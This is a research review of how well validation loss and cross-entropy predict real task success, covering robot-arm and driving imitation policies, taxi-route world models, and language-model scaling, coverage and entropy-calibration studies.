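The most direct test so far is Cowling's (2026) *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* The task was for a low-cost robot arm to pick up a green ball lying alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, held out 25, and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest. Two of the four policy families, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learn from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 start from pretrained models. Cowling compared held-out scores for 82 checkpoints (saved versions of the trained policies) with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm, each lasting up to 30 seconds.

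The families have different training losses, so Cowling also measured action error. This is the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated joint positions, over the steps the robot would carry out before predicting again. The table gives rank correlations between this error and success. A negative number means policies with lower error succeeded more often. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on recordings without the idle time before the demonstrator's first movement.

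| Policy | Held-out error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among policies with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Within each family, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but mainly because error and success both depend on the amount of data. Going from 12 to 200 demonstrations cut the error by 31% to 40%. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. Cowling simulated results in which only the number of demonstrations affected success, and the correlations (middle column) were about the same. None of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from zero.

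The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because most checkpoints had only ten attempts, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in each success rate. The success rates of the ACT policies trained on the same data also differed by no more than chance would explain, so there was little difference for the error to predict. SmolVLA is a clearer case. Four policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds moved the arm at all in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their held-out errors differed by only about 1%.

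Between families, policies with lower error tended to do worse. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. With only five entries to rank, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because errors grow with distance into the future and ACT's error covers 100 steps while Diffusion Policy's covers 24. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have the same horizon, 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%.

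These results all come from one task on one robot arm in one laboratory. Cowling also tested only final checkpoints on the robot, so the study doesn't establish whether action error tracks success during a training run.

### An arm that never starts

In the most common failure, the arm never left its rest position. This happened in 96% of attempts by Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings and 47% of attempts by SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π0.5. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved. The closest they come is the idle time at the start, where a policy that never moves does well because staying still is the right prediction on almost every frame.

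Removing the idle time from the training recordings raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, but its validation scores got slightly worse. The validation scores before and after the change come from different held-out frames, so they aren't strictly comparable, but nobody would have predicted such an improvement from them.

Held-out error was informative about success once the arm moved. For SmolVLA, its correlation was only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success among the attempts that did start. The gap between SmolVLA and π0.5 also nearly vanishes among those attempts, with success rates of 71% and 73%. Cowling therefore recommends reporting starts and success after starting separately. A possible offline test would be to show a policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm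 within a second.

Part of the problem was that the room was dimmer during the robot tests than during recording. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings started in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. A held-out set recorded under the training conditions would not reveal this problem either.

None of these scores is cross-entropy, but cross-entropy averaged over frames would have nearly the same blind spot. Suppose a demonstrator has a 1 in 60 chance of starting to move on each frame, an average wait of two seconds at 30 frames a second. A policy matches the demonstrator except that its chance of starting is 1 in 10,000. Its excess log loss is about 4 nats per demonstration. Cowling's held-out demonstrations average 535 frames, so that comes to only 0.008 nats per frame. On the robot, the policy would stay still for the full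 30 seconds in 91% of attempts. This doesn't contradict the imitation bound, which guarantees nothing when the total excess is 4 nats, however small the per-frame average.

### Shortcuts that work only in the recordings

Driving policies have a similar fault, called the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stopped car usually stays stopped, so a policy that knows the car's speed can learn to predict "stay stopped" whenever the speed is zero, and then never pull away. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes the general problem, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. Such a cue can predict held-out actions very well because the demonstrator's behaviour keeps it reliable, but it can become unreliable when the policy drives and its own behaviour produces the cue.

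*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common case in which the cue is the demonstrator's previous action. Suppose a driver switches between accelerating and braking on one frame in 100. A policy that ignores the road and gives the previous action a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.056 nats per frame, compared with 0.69 for guessing. When driving, it would copy its own last action and switch pedals at random. A policy that predicts every switch from the road would score 0, so the copying policy's excess is 56 nats over 1,000 frames, and the problem is again easier to see in this total than in the per-frame average.

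Researchers disagree about whether these failures come from causal confusion or simply from the shift to situations the policy has created. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that the problem remains unsolved under either name. Most remedies target one kind of shortcut, and nobody has shown that any of them transfers to another. *GABRIL* (2025), for instance, uses recordings of where people look to steer a policy towards the relevant parts of an image. The general remedy is to let the policy act and ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations it reaches, but this takes a lot of the demonstrator's time. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help at all, because a policy can sometimes reproduce part of the demonstrator's action exactly by copying its input.

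### Validation loss that rises as the policy improves

In Cowling's study, the losses used to train Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA were misleading even as a measure of learning. Measured on held-out data, they were lowest at the first saved checkpoint, whatever the number of demonstrations, and then rose to between two and five times that value. Meanwhile, with 200 demonstrations, action error fell by 29% for Diffusion Policy on full recordings and by 12% for SmolVLA. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

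The held-out loss can rise while the robot's actions improve because of how these policies learn. During training, the developer adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and the network learns to remove it. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a usable sequence remains. The loss averages the network's errors over all noise levels, but the robot carries out only the final sequence. After long training on a few demonstrations, the network pulls any noisy input towards sequences it was trained on. The right sequence for a held-out frame isn't one of those, so many of the network's corrections are confidently wrong and the loss rises. The final output is still close to a training sequence, and it fits the situation increasingly well as training continues.

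How far this applies to cross-entropy depends on the loss. ACT's loss is the absolute error of its actions, which is, up to constants, the log loss of a forecast with a fixed spread. This loss stayed flat, as did action error. The repair loss is not related as simply to the probability of the demonstrated action. It gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood under one weighting of the noise levels, but standard training uses a different weighting. The rise in Cowling's curves is therefore not direct evidence about cross-entropy.

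An older study has more direct evidence. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained policies that forecast each action as a mixture of five normal distributions. Their validation loss is negative log-likelihood, the continuous version of cross-entropy. They tested checkpoints throughout training, with 50 simulated attempts each. In the Square task, an arm puts a square nut on a rod, and in Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. Some policies received exact object positions and others camera images. The table gives success rates for three ways of choosing a checkpoint:

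| Task and input | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions | 7% | 74% | 84% |
| Square, images | 35% | 65% | 82% |
| Transport, object positions | 4% | 59% | 71% |
| Transport, images | 0% | 59% | 72% |

The last column is slightly too high because each figure is the maximum of 30 or more noisy measurements. The last checkpoint wasn't selected this way, and it still succeeded far more often than the one with the lowest loss. A larger validation set didn't help. When Mandlekar and colleagues held out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10%, the lowest-loss checkpoint succeeded 2.7% of the time on Square and the best one 80.7%. Training ran for 2,000 rounds with object positions and 600 with images, where a round is a fixed number of network updates. The loss was lowest after 100 to 300 rounds, then climbed while success kept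 rising for a long time.

Overconfidence probably explains much of this. Suppose a policy predicts a joint position with a standard deviation of 0.1 and is off by 0.1. After more training, it is off by only 0.08 but gives a standard deviation of 0.01. For an error $e$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss is

$$\ln\sigma + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

so it rises by 29 nats although the action has improved. In the simulated attempts, Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the learned standard deviations with a tiny fixed value, so the mistake that raised the loss had no effect on the robot. This is a form of the objective mismatch described earlier, and it can arise whenever a system acts on its best guess and ignores the stated uncertainty.

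Another result in the same study is consistent with causal confusion. Adding the speed of the robot's hand and fingers to the inputs cut success from 84% to 43% on Square and from 71% to 9% on Transport. Extra inputs can't raise the lowest achievable loss, but these made the policy much worse at both tasks. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to information it didn't need.

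### Testing drivers without letting them drive

Driving researchers had compared held-out error with performance a few years earlier. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car through a simulated town while the expert's program handled the throttle and brake. They measured how often each network reached its destination. The usual validation measure was the squared steering error on images recorded by a forward-facing camera while the expert drove. Among the better half of the models, scored at several stages of training, the correlation between this error and success had an absolute value of only 0.39.

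Better test data raised the correlation considerably. Adding disturbances to the expert's steering, so that the recordings included recoveries, brought it to 0.54. Adding images from two side cameras brought it to 0.77. A camera pointing 30 degrees to the side shows roughly what the car would see if it had turned off course, so these images test the policy in situations that its own mistakes could lead to.

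Changing the error measure also helped, though by less. On the original images, absolute error had a correlation of 0.61, and checking only whether the model steered in the correct direction (left, right or straight ahead) gave 0.65. Squared error was the worst measure tested, even though it gives most weight to large errors, which one might expect to cause crashes. Codevilla and colleagues also used the scores as a developer would, to choose the best setting for each of six design options in each of two towns. Choosing by squared error found the best driver in 6 of the 12 cases, while choosing at random would find it in nearly five on average. Choosing by a measure that counts errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle found it in 10.

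Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The model that crashed followed straight roads well but made a large error in a turn, which was too brief to affect the average much. Average accuracy also hid poor performance on turns in recordings of real driving. On dashboard videos, two networks predicted the driver's choice among four actions with 78% and 83% accuracy overall, but only 32% and 51% on turns. Nobody let these networks drive, so the video results can't confirm that errors on turns lead to crashes.

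Developers still rely heavily on such recordings. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds it unclear whether current offline evaluation reflects performance on the road and proposes a new measure that works on recorded data without detailed labels for the surrounding traffic.

### Taxi routes that fail after a detour

The best-known example for ordinary cross-entropy on tokens is a language model of taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented each trip through Manhattan as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. They trained transformers to predict the next turn on three datasets, which contained shortest routes, shortest routes under randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. For each dataset, they kept the model with the best held-out performance.

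In all three cases, nearly 100% of the top predictions were legal turns. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of unseen pairs of origin and destination. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of trips that remained valid:

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
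|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-route sequences average about 41 tokens, so a detour rate of 1% affects roughly a third of trips. Roughly a third of trips failed, so one wrong turn was usually enough to make a trip fail. Neither the training data nor the test data showed a taxi that had just left the shortest route, because every trip in both followed it. The random-walk model had far more training data, but that can't be the main reason it was more robust. The altered-route model was just as large and had fourteen times as much data as the shortest-route model, yet it was no more robust.

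Vafa and colleagues used a version of Connect Four to show why a test of legal turns can be so uninformative. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no knowledge of the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end. They proposed testing longer continuations instead. Two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination should allow the same next moves, but even the random-walk model treated such routes consistently only about half the time. They concluded that the models had not learned a coherent map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) chose the same benchmark because it exposes broken routes that next-step prediction misses.

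For the random-walk model, that conclusion now looks too strong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Shifting the encoded position changed the next turn to match, so the model does use its map. It fails because it sometimes loses track of the taxi's position, mostly late in a trip when the destination is still far away. Such situations make up 0.1% of the model's usual cases but 5.4% of those in a test with distant destinations, an importance ratio of 54. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct position raised success on a hard detour test from 63% to 72%.

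The shortest-route model did lack a good map, since only 13% of intersections were readable to the same standard. The two models therefore failed for different reasons, and neither reason could be inferred from their nearly perfect scores on legal turns.

### When actions are continuous

Taxi turns and words are discrete, so a policy can match the demonstrator exactly for long stretches. The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for log loss depends on these exact matches. But a joint angle is a real number, and a learned policy will almost never reproduce it exactly. If the demonstrator always gives the same command in the same situation, the total variation distance between the two policies is 1 however small the error, and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

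Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this is more than a weakness of the proof. They consider systems that are stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control. Even so, for any method that learns a smooth policy without memory, whose randomness doesn't depend on the situation, there is a problem on which

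$$\text{error in use} \ge C\min\left(1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon,\; c\right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon$ is, up to a constant, an error that some learner can achieve on the demonstrator's states. $C$ and $c$ don't depend on $H$. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two possible systems that a learner can't reliably tell apart from the recordings. Each has its own demonstrator, who keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either demonstrator. A learner that copies closely therefore risks applying corrections suited to the other system, and each correction then makes the next error larger. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands led to larger errors at first but did better in the end than every learned policy.

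Developers can return to discrete actions, and to cross-entropy, by dividing each command's range into bins. With 256 bins for a joint that turns through 180 degrees, a policy that always predicts the right bin has zero cross-entropy but can still be off by 0.35 degrees. If errors grew by 5% per step, an error of that size would reach 46 degrees after 100 steps. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the effect of binning grows only polynomially with the length of the run if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition.

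Predicting several actions at once also helps. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that long enough chunks of actions keep errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without any control. The robot doesn't react to its own errors while it carries out a chunk, so they have time to die away. All four of Cowling's policies work in chunks, which may be one reason their held-out error predicted success fairly well once the arm moved.

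If the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in every case. Zhang and colleagues show that adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions in some of the recordings is enough to prevent this growth, because the recordings then include examples of the demonstrator recovering. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as repeatedly asking the demonstrator for corrections.

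## Comparisons of language models by loss and by task success

A language model trained to predict text is also copying demonstrations, in this case by human writers. Researchers can score many language models on the same texts and tasks, so there is far more evidence for language models than for robots. Most of it concerns ordinary cross-entropy.

### Models from the same recipe

Loss ranks models very well if they differ only in size, learning rate or training time. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on simple children's stories, one for each combination of two sizes and three learning rates, and saved each model at three points in training. A larger language model then rated 200 story continuations by each of the 18 saved models on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between mean loss and rating was −0.977, so a model with a lower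 loss almost always received a higher rating.

The pattern also holds on standard tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes with different methods for using limited text more effectively, and all the runs fell on a single curve of task performance against validation loss. Small models score close to chance on hard tasks such as programming, so for those tasks the paper measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, which means that part of the result only relates one loss to another.

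Small differences in loss are harder to link to differences in task success. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a model with 150 million parameters. Every method that lowered the loss also raised the mean accuracy on five tasks above the baseline's 41.0%, but the model with the lowest loss had only the second-highest accuracy. A gap of 0.05 nats in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, and scores on single tasks were too noisy to rank the methods precisely. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) got smoother trends by measuring the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy.

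### Forecasting task scores from loss

Developers also want to forecast how well a model will do on a task once more training has lowered its loss to $L$. A common formula is an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

where $b$ is close to the accuracy of guessing. The developer fits $a$, $b$, $k$ and $L_0$ to earlier results on the same task.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Loss can still rank models correctly on some of these 28 tasks. After a sudden jump, the models with lower loss are still the better ones, but nobody could have forecast the jump from the earlier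 part of the curve.

The relationship between loss and task scores can also depend on how researchers run the test. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. On a set of yes/no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information. They trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier accuracies and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual words. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss, even though the curve was given the true future loss. The network also ranked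 competing models correctly 77% of the time, against about 64% for the curve.

Much of this gain came from tracking accuracy itself. On eight of ten standard benchmarks, a version of the network given only earlier accuracies had a lower error than one also given the average probability. Adding the individual probabilities reduced the error on all ten, so they contain information that averaging removes.

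Further training can weaken the link between loss and success. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small, then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. In three of five groups, some models with a lower loss before fine-tuning did worse after it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss can keep falling while translation quality declines.

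### Choosing the text to score

Models trained on different data have to be compared by their loss on the same text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which also includes code. The RedPajama models did better on questions about conversations than C4 models with the same loss on web text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on code. Loss on code depends partly on how much code a model has seen, which has little to do with understanding a conversation.

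The same problem arises when developers compress a model. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compression methods by perplexity on Wikipedia text and by performance on financial tasks. The perplexity ranking matched the methods' ranking on text classification but not on numerical questions. The GPTQ method had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all the numerical tests.

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured the losses of 90 public models on text from tens of thousands of websites, then looked for sites where a lower loss went with a higher benchmark score. With so many sites and only 90 models, some strong correlations will arise by chance. Training new models on text from the highest-ranked sites gave better evidence. With 160 million parameters, these models beat those trained on data chosen by an established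 selection method on all eight benchmarks. In later experiments planned in advance, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method also beat the best hand-built filter on an average of 22 benchmarks when both selected from lightly filtered data. On heavily filtered data, their scores were close.

### Large losses on a few tokens

Mean loss becomes unreliable when training improves most predictions but makes a few much worse. Guo and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. At each step they kept only the teacher's $K$ likeliest tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. The student therefore learns to give almost no probability to any other token. All the models in the table have the same size and architecture:

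| Model | Mean loss, nats | Median loss | 95th percentile | Story rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student had the worst mean loss and the best rating. Its lead in rating was statistically significant over the student trained on all tokens, but not over the teacher. The loss exceeded 10 nats on 2.9% of tokens for the top-5 student and 0.4% for the teacher. The extra 2.5% of tokens add about 0.25 nats to the top-5 student's mean loss, which is nearly the whole difference between its mean and the teacher's. The student can write a good children's story without the unusual words that cause these high losses. Similarly, truncation can improve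 a model's text while making its cross-entropy infinite.

Across 15 saved versions of the teacher and students, the rank correlation with the rating was −0.19 for mean loss and −0.91 for median loss. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the 95th percentile along with the mean, and counting how often these measures agree on which of two models is better. The mean and median agreed on 96% of pairs among the 18 ordinary models but only 51% among the distilled models and their teacher. A developer can therefore treat low agreement as a sign that the mean may be unreliable, before running a test of quality.

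In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model 120 invented facts and tested it on new wordings of the questions. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the training data, mean loss rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346 nats, but the share of wrong answers rose only from about 12% to 15%. The largest losses came mostly from fill-in-the-blank wordings, where the model tended to write a question mark, though it could still give the same facts when asked in other ways.

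Over all twelve passes, the correlation with the failure rate was 0.84 for median loss and 0.27 for mean loss. But median loss kept falling to the end, so a developer who chose the version with the lowest median would have picked the last, which had 84.8% accuracy. The mean and the 95th percentile of loss were both lowest for the fourth version, which was the most accurate at 87.7%. The median's high correlation probably comes from the first few passes, when it and the failure rate fell together.

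The median loss is also a poor indicator of safety, because it does not change if the worst 49% of a model's predictions become arbitrarily worse. Guo and colleagues still recommend the mean when rare tokens matter. They tested only small models on stories and invented facts.

### Good answers the model almost never gives

Best-of-N can succeed even when the model is usually wrong, provided that good answers are not too rare. *The Coverage Principle* therefore replaces cross-entropy with the coverage profile. Let $r = p(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of a response's true probability to the probability the model assigns it. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln r$ over real responses, and the coverage profile is the share of real responses for which $r$ is at least $N$.

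The bound given earlier follows in one line. The average of $1/r$ over real responses is at most 1, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \ge \mathbb{E}_p\left[\ln r - 1 + \frac{1}{r}\right] \ge (\ln N - 1)\,\Pr_p(r \ge N)$$

The expression in square brackets is never negative, and it is at least $\ln N - 1$ whenever $r \ge N$. Dividing by $\ln N - 1 = \ln(N/e)$ gives the bound.

The KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, but the coverage profile counts each response only once. Suppose a model is perfect on 99% of prompts but loses 0.5 nats per token on the other 1%, which are unfamiliar. The mean divergence is 1% of 50 nats, or 0.5 nats, for responses of 100 tokens, and 5 nats for responses of 1,000 tokens. With $N = 1{,}000$, the bound rises from 8.5% to 85%, but the true coverage profile stays at 1% because the model still does badly only on the unfamiliar prompts.

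*The Coverage Principle* proves that ordinary training on log loss tends to produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is large. If a model makes some share of the training responses at least $N$ times less likely than the true distribution does, its loss on each of them is at least $\ln N$ nats higher, so it can't have the lowest training loss unless it makes up the difference on other responses. The resulting guarantee doesn't explicitly depend on response length, and part of it improves as $N$ grows. It assumes that the true distribution is among the candidate models and that training finds the exact minimum. For the usual step-by-step training method, the paper constructs a case in which coverage gets worse with length, and shows that rescaling each training step prevents this.

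The researchers used an artificial reasoning task on graphs for which they knew the true distribution. They trained models on responses of three lengths. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to the response length, while the coverage profile was about the same for all three lengths. During a training run, the KL divergence fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. The researchers also measured how often at least one of 4, 8 or 12 attempts was correct. KL divergence and coverage predicted this success rate about equally well for the smaller numbers of attempts, but coverage predicted it better for the larger numbers.

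The coverage profile has the drawback that developers generally can't compute it for real text. *The Coverage Principle* therefore proposes a tournament between models. For each pair, the developer counts the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. A model's score is its worst result against any rival, and the lowest score wins:

$$\hat q = \arg\min_{q}\,\max_{q'}\;\frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{i : \frac{q'(y_i \mid x_i)}{q(y_i \mid x_i)} \ge N\right\}\right|$$

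Suppose model A gives 2% of held-out answers a thousandth of the probability that model B gives them, and B gives a different 0.5% a thousandth of the probability that A gives them. On the remaining answers, A's loss is 0.2 nats lower. A's mean loss is then about 0.09 nats per answer lower, but B wins the tournament with $N = 1{,}000$. B may be the better choice for a system that draws a few hundred answers and has a reliable checker.

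On the graph task, which is a small test, selecting by tournament gave better versions of the model than selecting by lowest KL divergence. The paper also proves a guarantee that doesn't require the true distribution to be among the candidates. For example, with $N = 10{,}000$, the winner's coverage profile at a million draws is at most the best candidate's profile at 100 draws plus 1% and a sampling error, up to constant factors. The large gap between 100 and a million draws avoids the sharp cut-off that makes exact comparisons of coverage impossible, but it also makes the guarantee weak.

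### Several right answers

A mathematics problem may have many correct solutions, but the training data usually contain only one. Cross-entropy is the same whether the model assigns the remaining probability to other correct solutions or to wrong ones.

Suppose a problem has two correct methods and demonstrators use each half the time. One model uses each method 40% of the time and is wrong the other 20%. Another uses the first method 90% of the time and the second 10%, so it is never wrong. The first model still has the lower held-out loss, 0.92 nats compared with 1.20.

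Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, prove that minimising cross-entropy on the training data can select a bad model however many demonstrations there are. In their example, every question has two right answers and one wrong one, and the demonstrator gives each right answer half the time. One candidate model does the same. For each question, each of the other models gives a probability of 5/8 to one right answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one.

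If no question appears twice in the training data, there is always a candidate whose favourites match every demonstrated answer. Its training loss is 0.47 nats, compared with 0.69 for the true model, so training selects it, even though it is wrong a quarter of the time. Held-out data would reveal this mistake, because on new questions the candidate's favourites match the demonstrator only half the time and its loss averages 1.27 nats. The theorem therefore shows a problem with training loss, whereas the example with two methods also applies to held-out loss.

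Dhanakshirur and colleagues add a penalty on the model's entropy $H$ at each token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, H\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps some probability on the demonstrated solution, while the second discourages the model from spreading the rest over many alternatives. They fine-tuned models on one solution per problem and tested a single answer to each new problem:

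| Task and model size | Cross-entropy alone | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.1% | 58.2% ($\lambda = 8$) |
| Short Python programs, 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% ($\lambda = 1$) |
| Competition mathematics, 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% ($\lambda = 4$) |

The last column is slightly too high because it shows the best of several penalties, but every penalty tested gave some improvement. On the programming task, the gain shrank to 1.1 points at $\lambda = 6$. When Dhanakshirur and colleagues removed the reasoning from the training examples and left only the final answers, most of the gain disappeared. This supports their explanation, because each problem then has only one correct output.

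The penalty makes the model's probabilities less accurate. Suppose two tokens could come next, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 8$, the combined loss is lowest when the model assigns the more likely token a probability of about 0.99, which raises the expected cross-entropy from 0.67 to 1.8 nats. This can help a system that needs only one correct answer, but not one that uses the probabilities to judge risk.

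Lower entropy can also reduce coverage. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one solution and that solution is wrong, drawing a hundred answers hardly helps. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested only single answers and leave open whether their method helps when a system draws many. The better repair therefore depends on how the system will use the model, and neither is the same as choosing the model with the lowest loss.

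### Errors in the model's own text

As with robots, the held-out loss doesn't measure how a language model copes with its own mistakes. Entropy calibration, which *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* introduced in 2019, gives some information about this. A model is entropy calibrated if its average log loss on text it has written itself equals its average log loss on human text:

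$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\ln q(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\ln q(y \mid x)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the model's entropy. Developers can estimate both sides without knowing the true distribution. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) estimated both for models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, generating up to 1,024 tokens at a time. On human text, the loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. On text the models generated, the entropy per token kept rising, which earlier work had linked to increasingly incoherent writing.

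Larger models had lower losses but were not much better calibrated. On encyclopedia articles and stories, the calibration error fell roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model a hundred times larger would have an error only about 20% smaller. On computer programs the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would reduce the error by about 75%.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of rare words. If the $k$th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating a word that occurred only once among $m$ training words falls as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. They assume that generating such a word derails the rest of the text. With $\alpha = 1.5$, about the value for code, a thousand times as much data cuts the chance of derailment at each step by a factor of ten. With $\alpha = 1.1$, which is closer to ordinary prose,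 it cuts that chance by a factor of only about 1.9. The measured exponents roughly fit this theory, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

The known practical remedies, truncation and instruction tuning, lower the entropy but raise the loss on human text, so a developer who chose by loss would reject them. After instruction tuning, the largest models had too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that the entropy can in theory be corrected without raising the loss, by adjusting each token's probability according to the expected entropy of the text that would follow it. This requires an accurate predictor of that entropy, and they consider the procedure impractical, so it has not been tested on a real language model. Entropy calibration, like ordinary calibration, does not guarantee good text, because a model that ignores all context can achieve it.

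*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines factual errors in long answers by comparing each model with a stronger one, called the oracle. Larger models agreed with the oracle more often, and the average gap in log probability fell from 1.17 to 0.28 nats. But the gaps became more extreme relative to their usual spread. In the Qwen3 family, excess kurtosis, a standard measure of this, rose from 8.9 to 33.0. Chakrabarti concludes that a larger model diverges further from the oracle when it does disagree. Kurtosis alone does not establish that the divergence is larger in absolute terms, because the spread shrank as the models grew. It does show that more of the remaining disagreement came from rare, extreme cases, which an average can easily obscure.

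The title also exaggerates the practical problem. On one set of factual questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's rate rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The largest model deteriorated much more in relative terms but was still far more reliable at the end.

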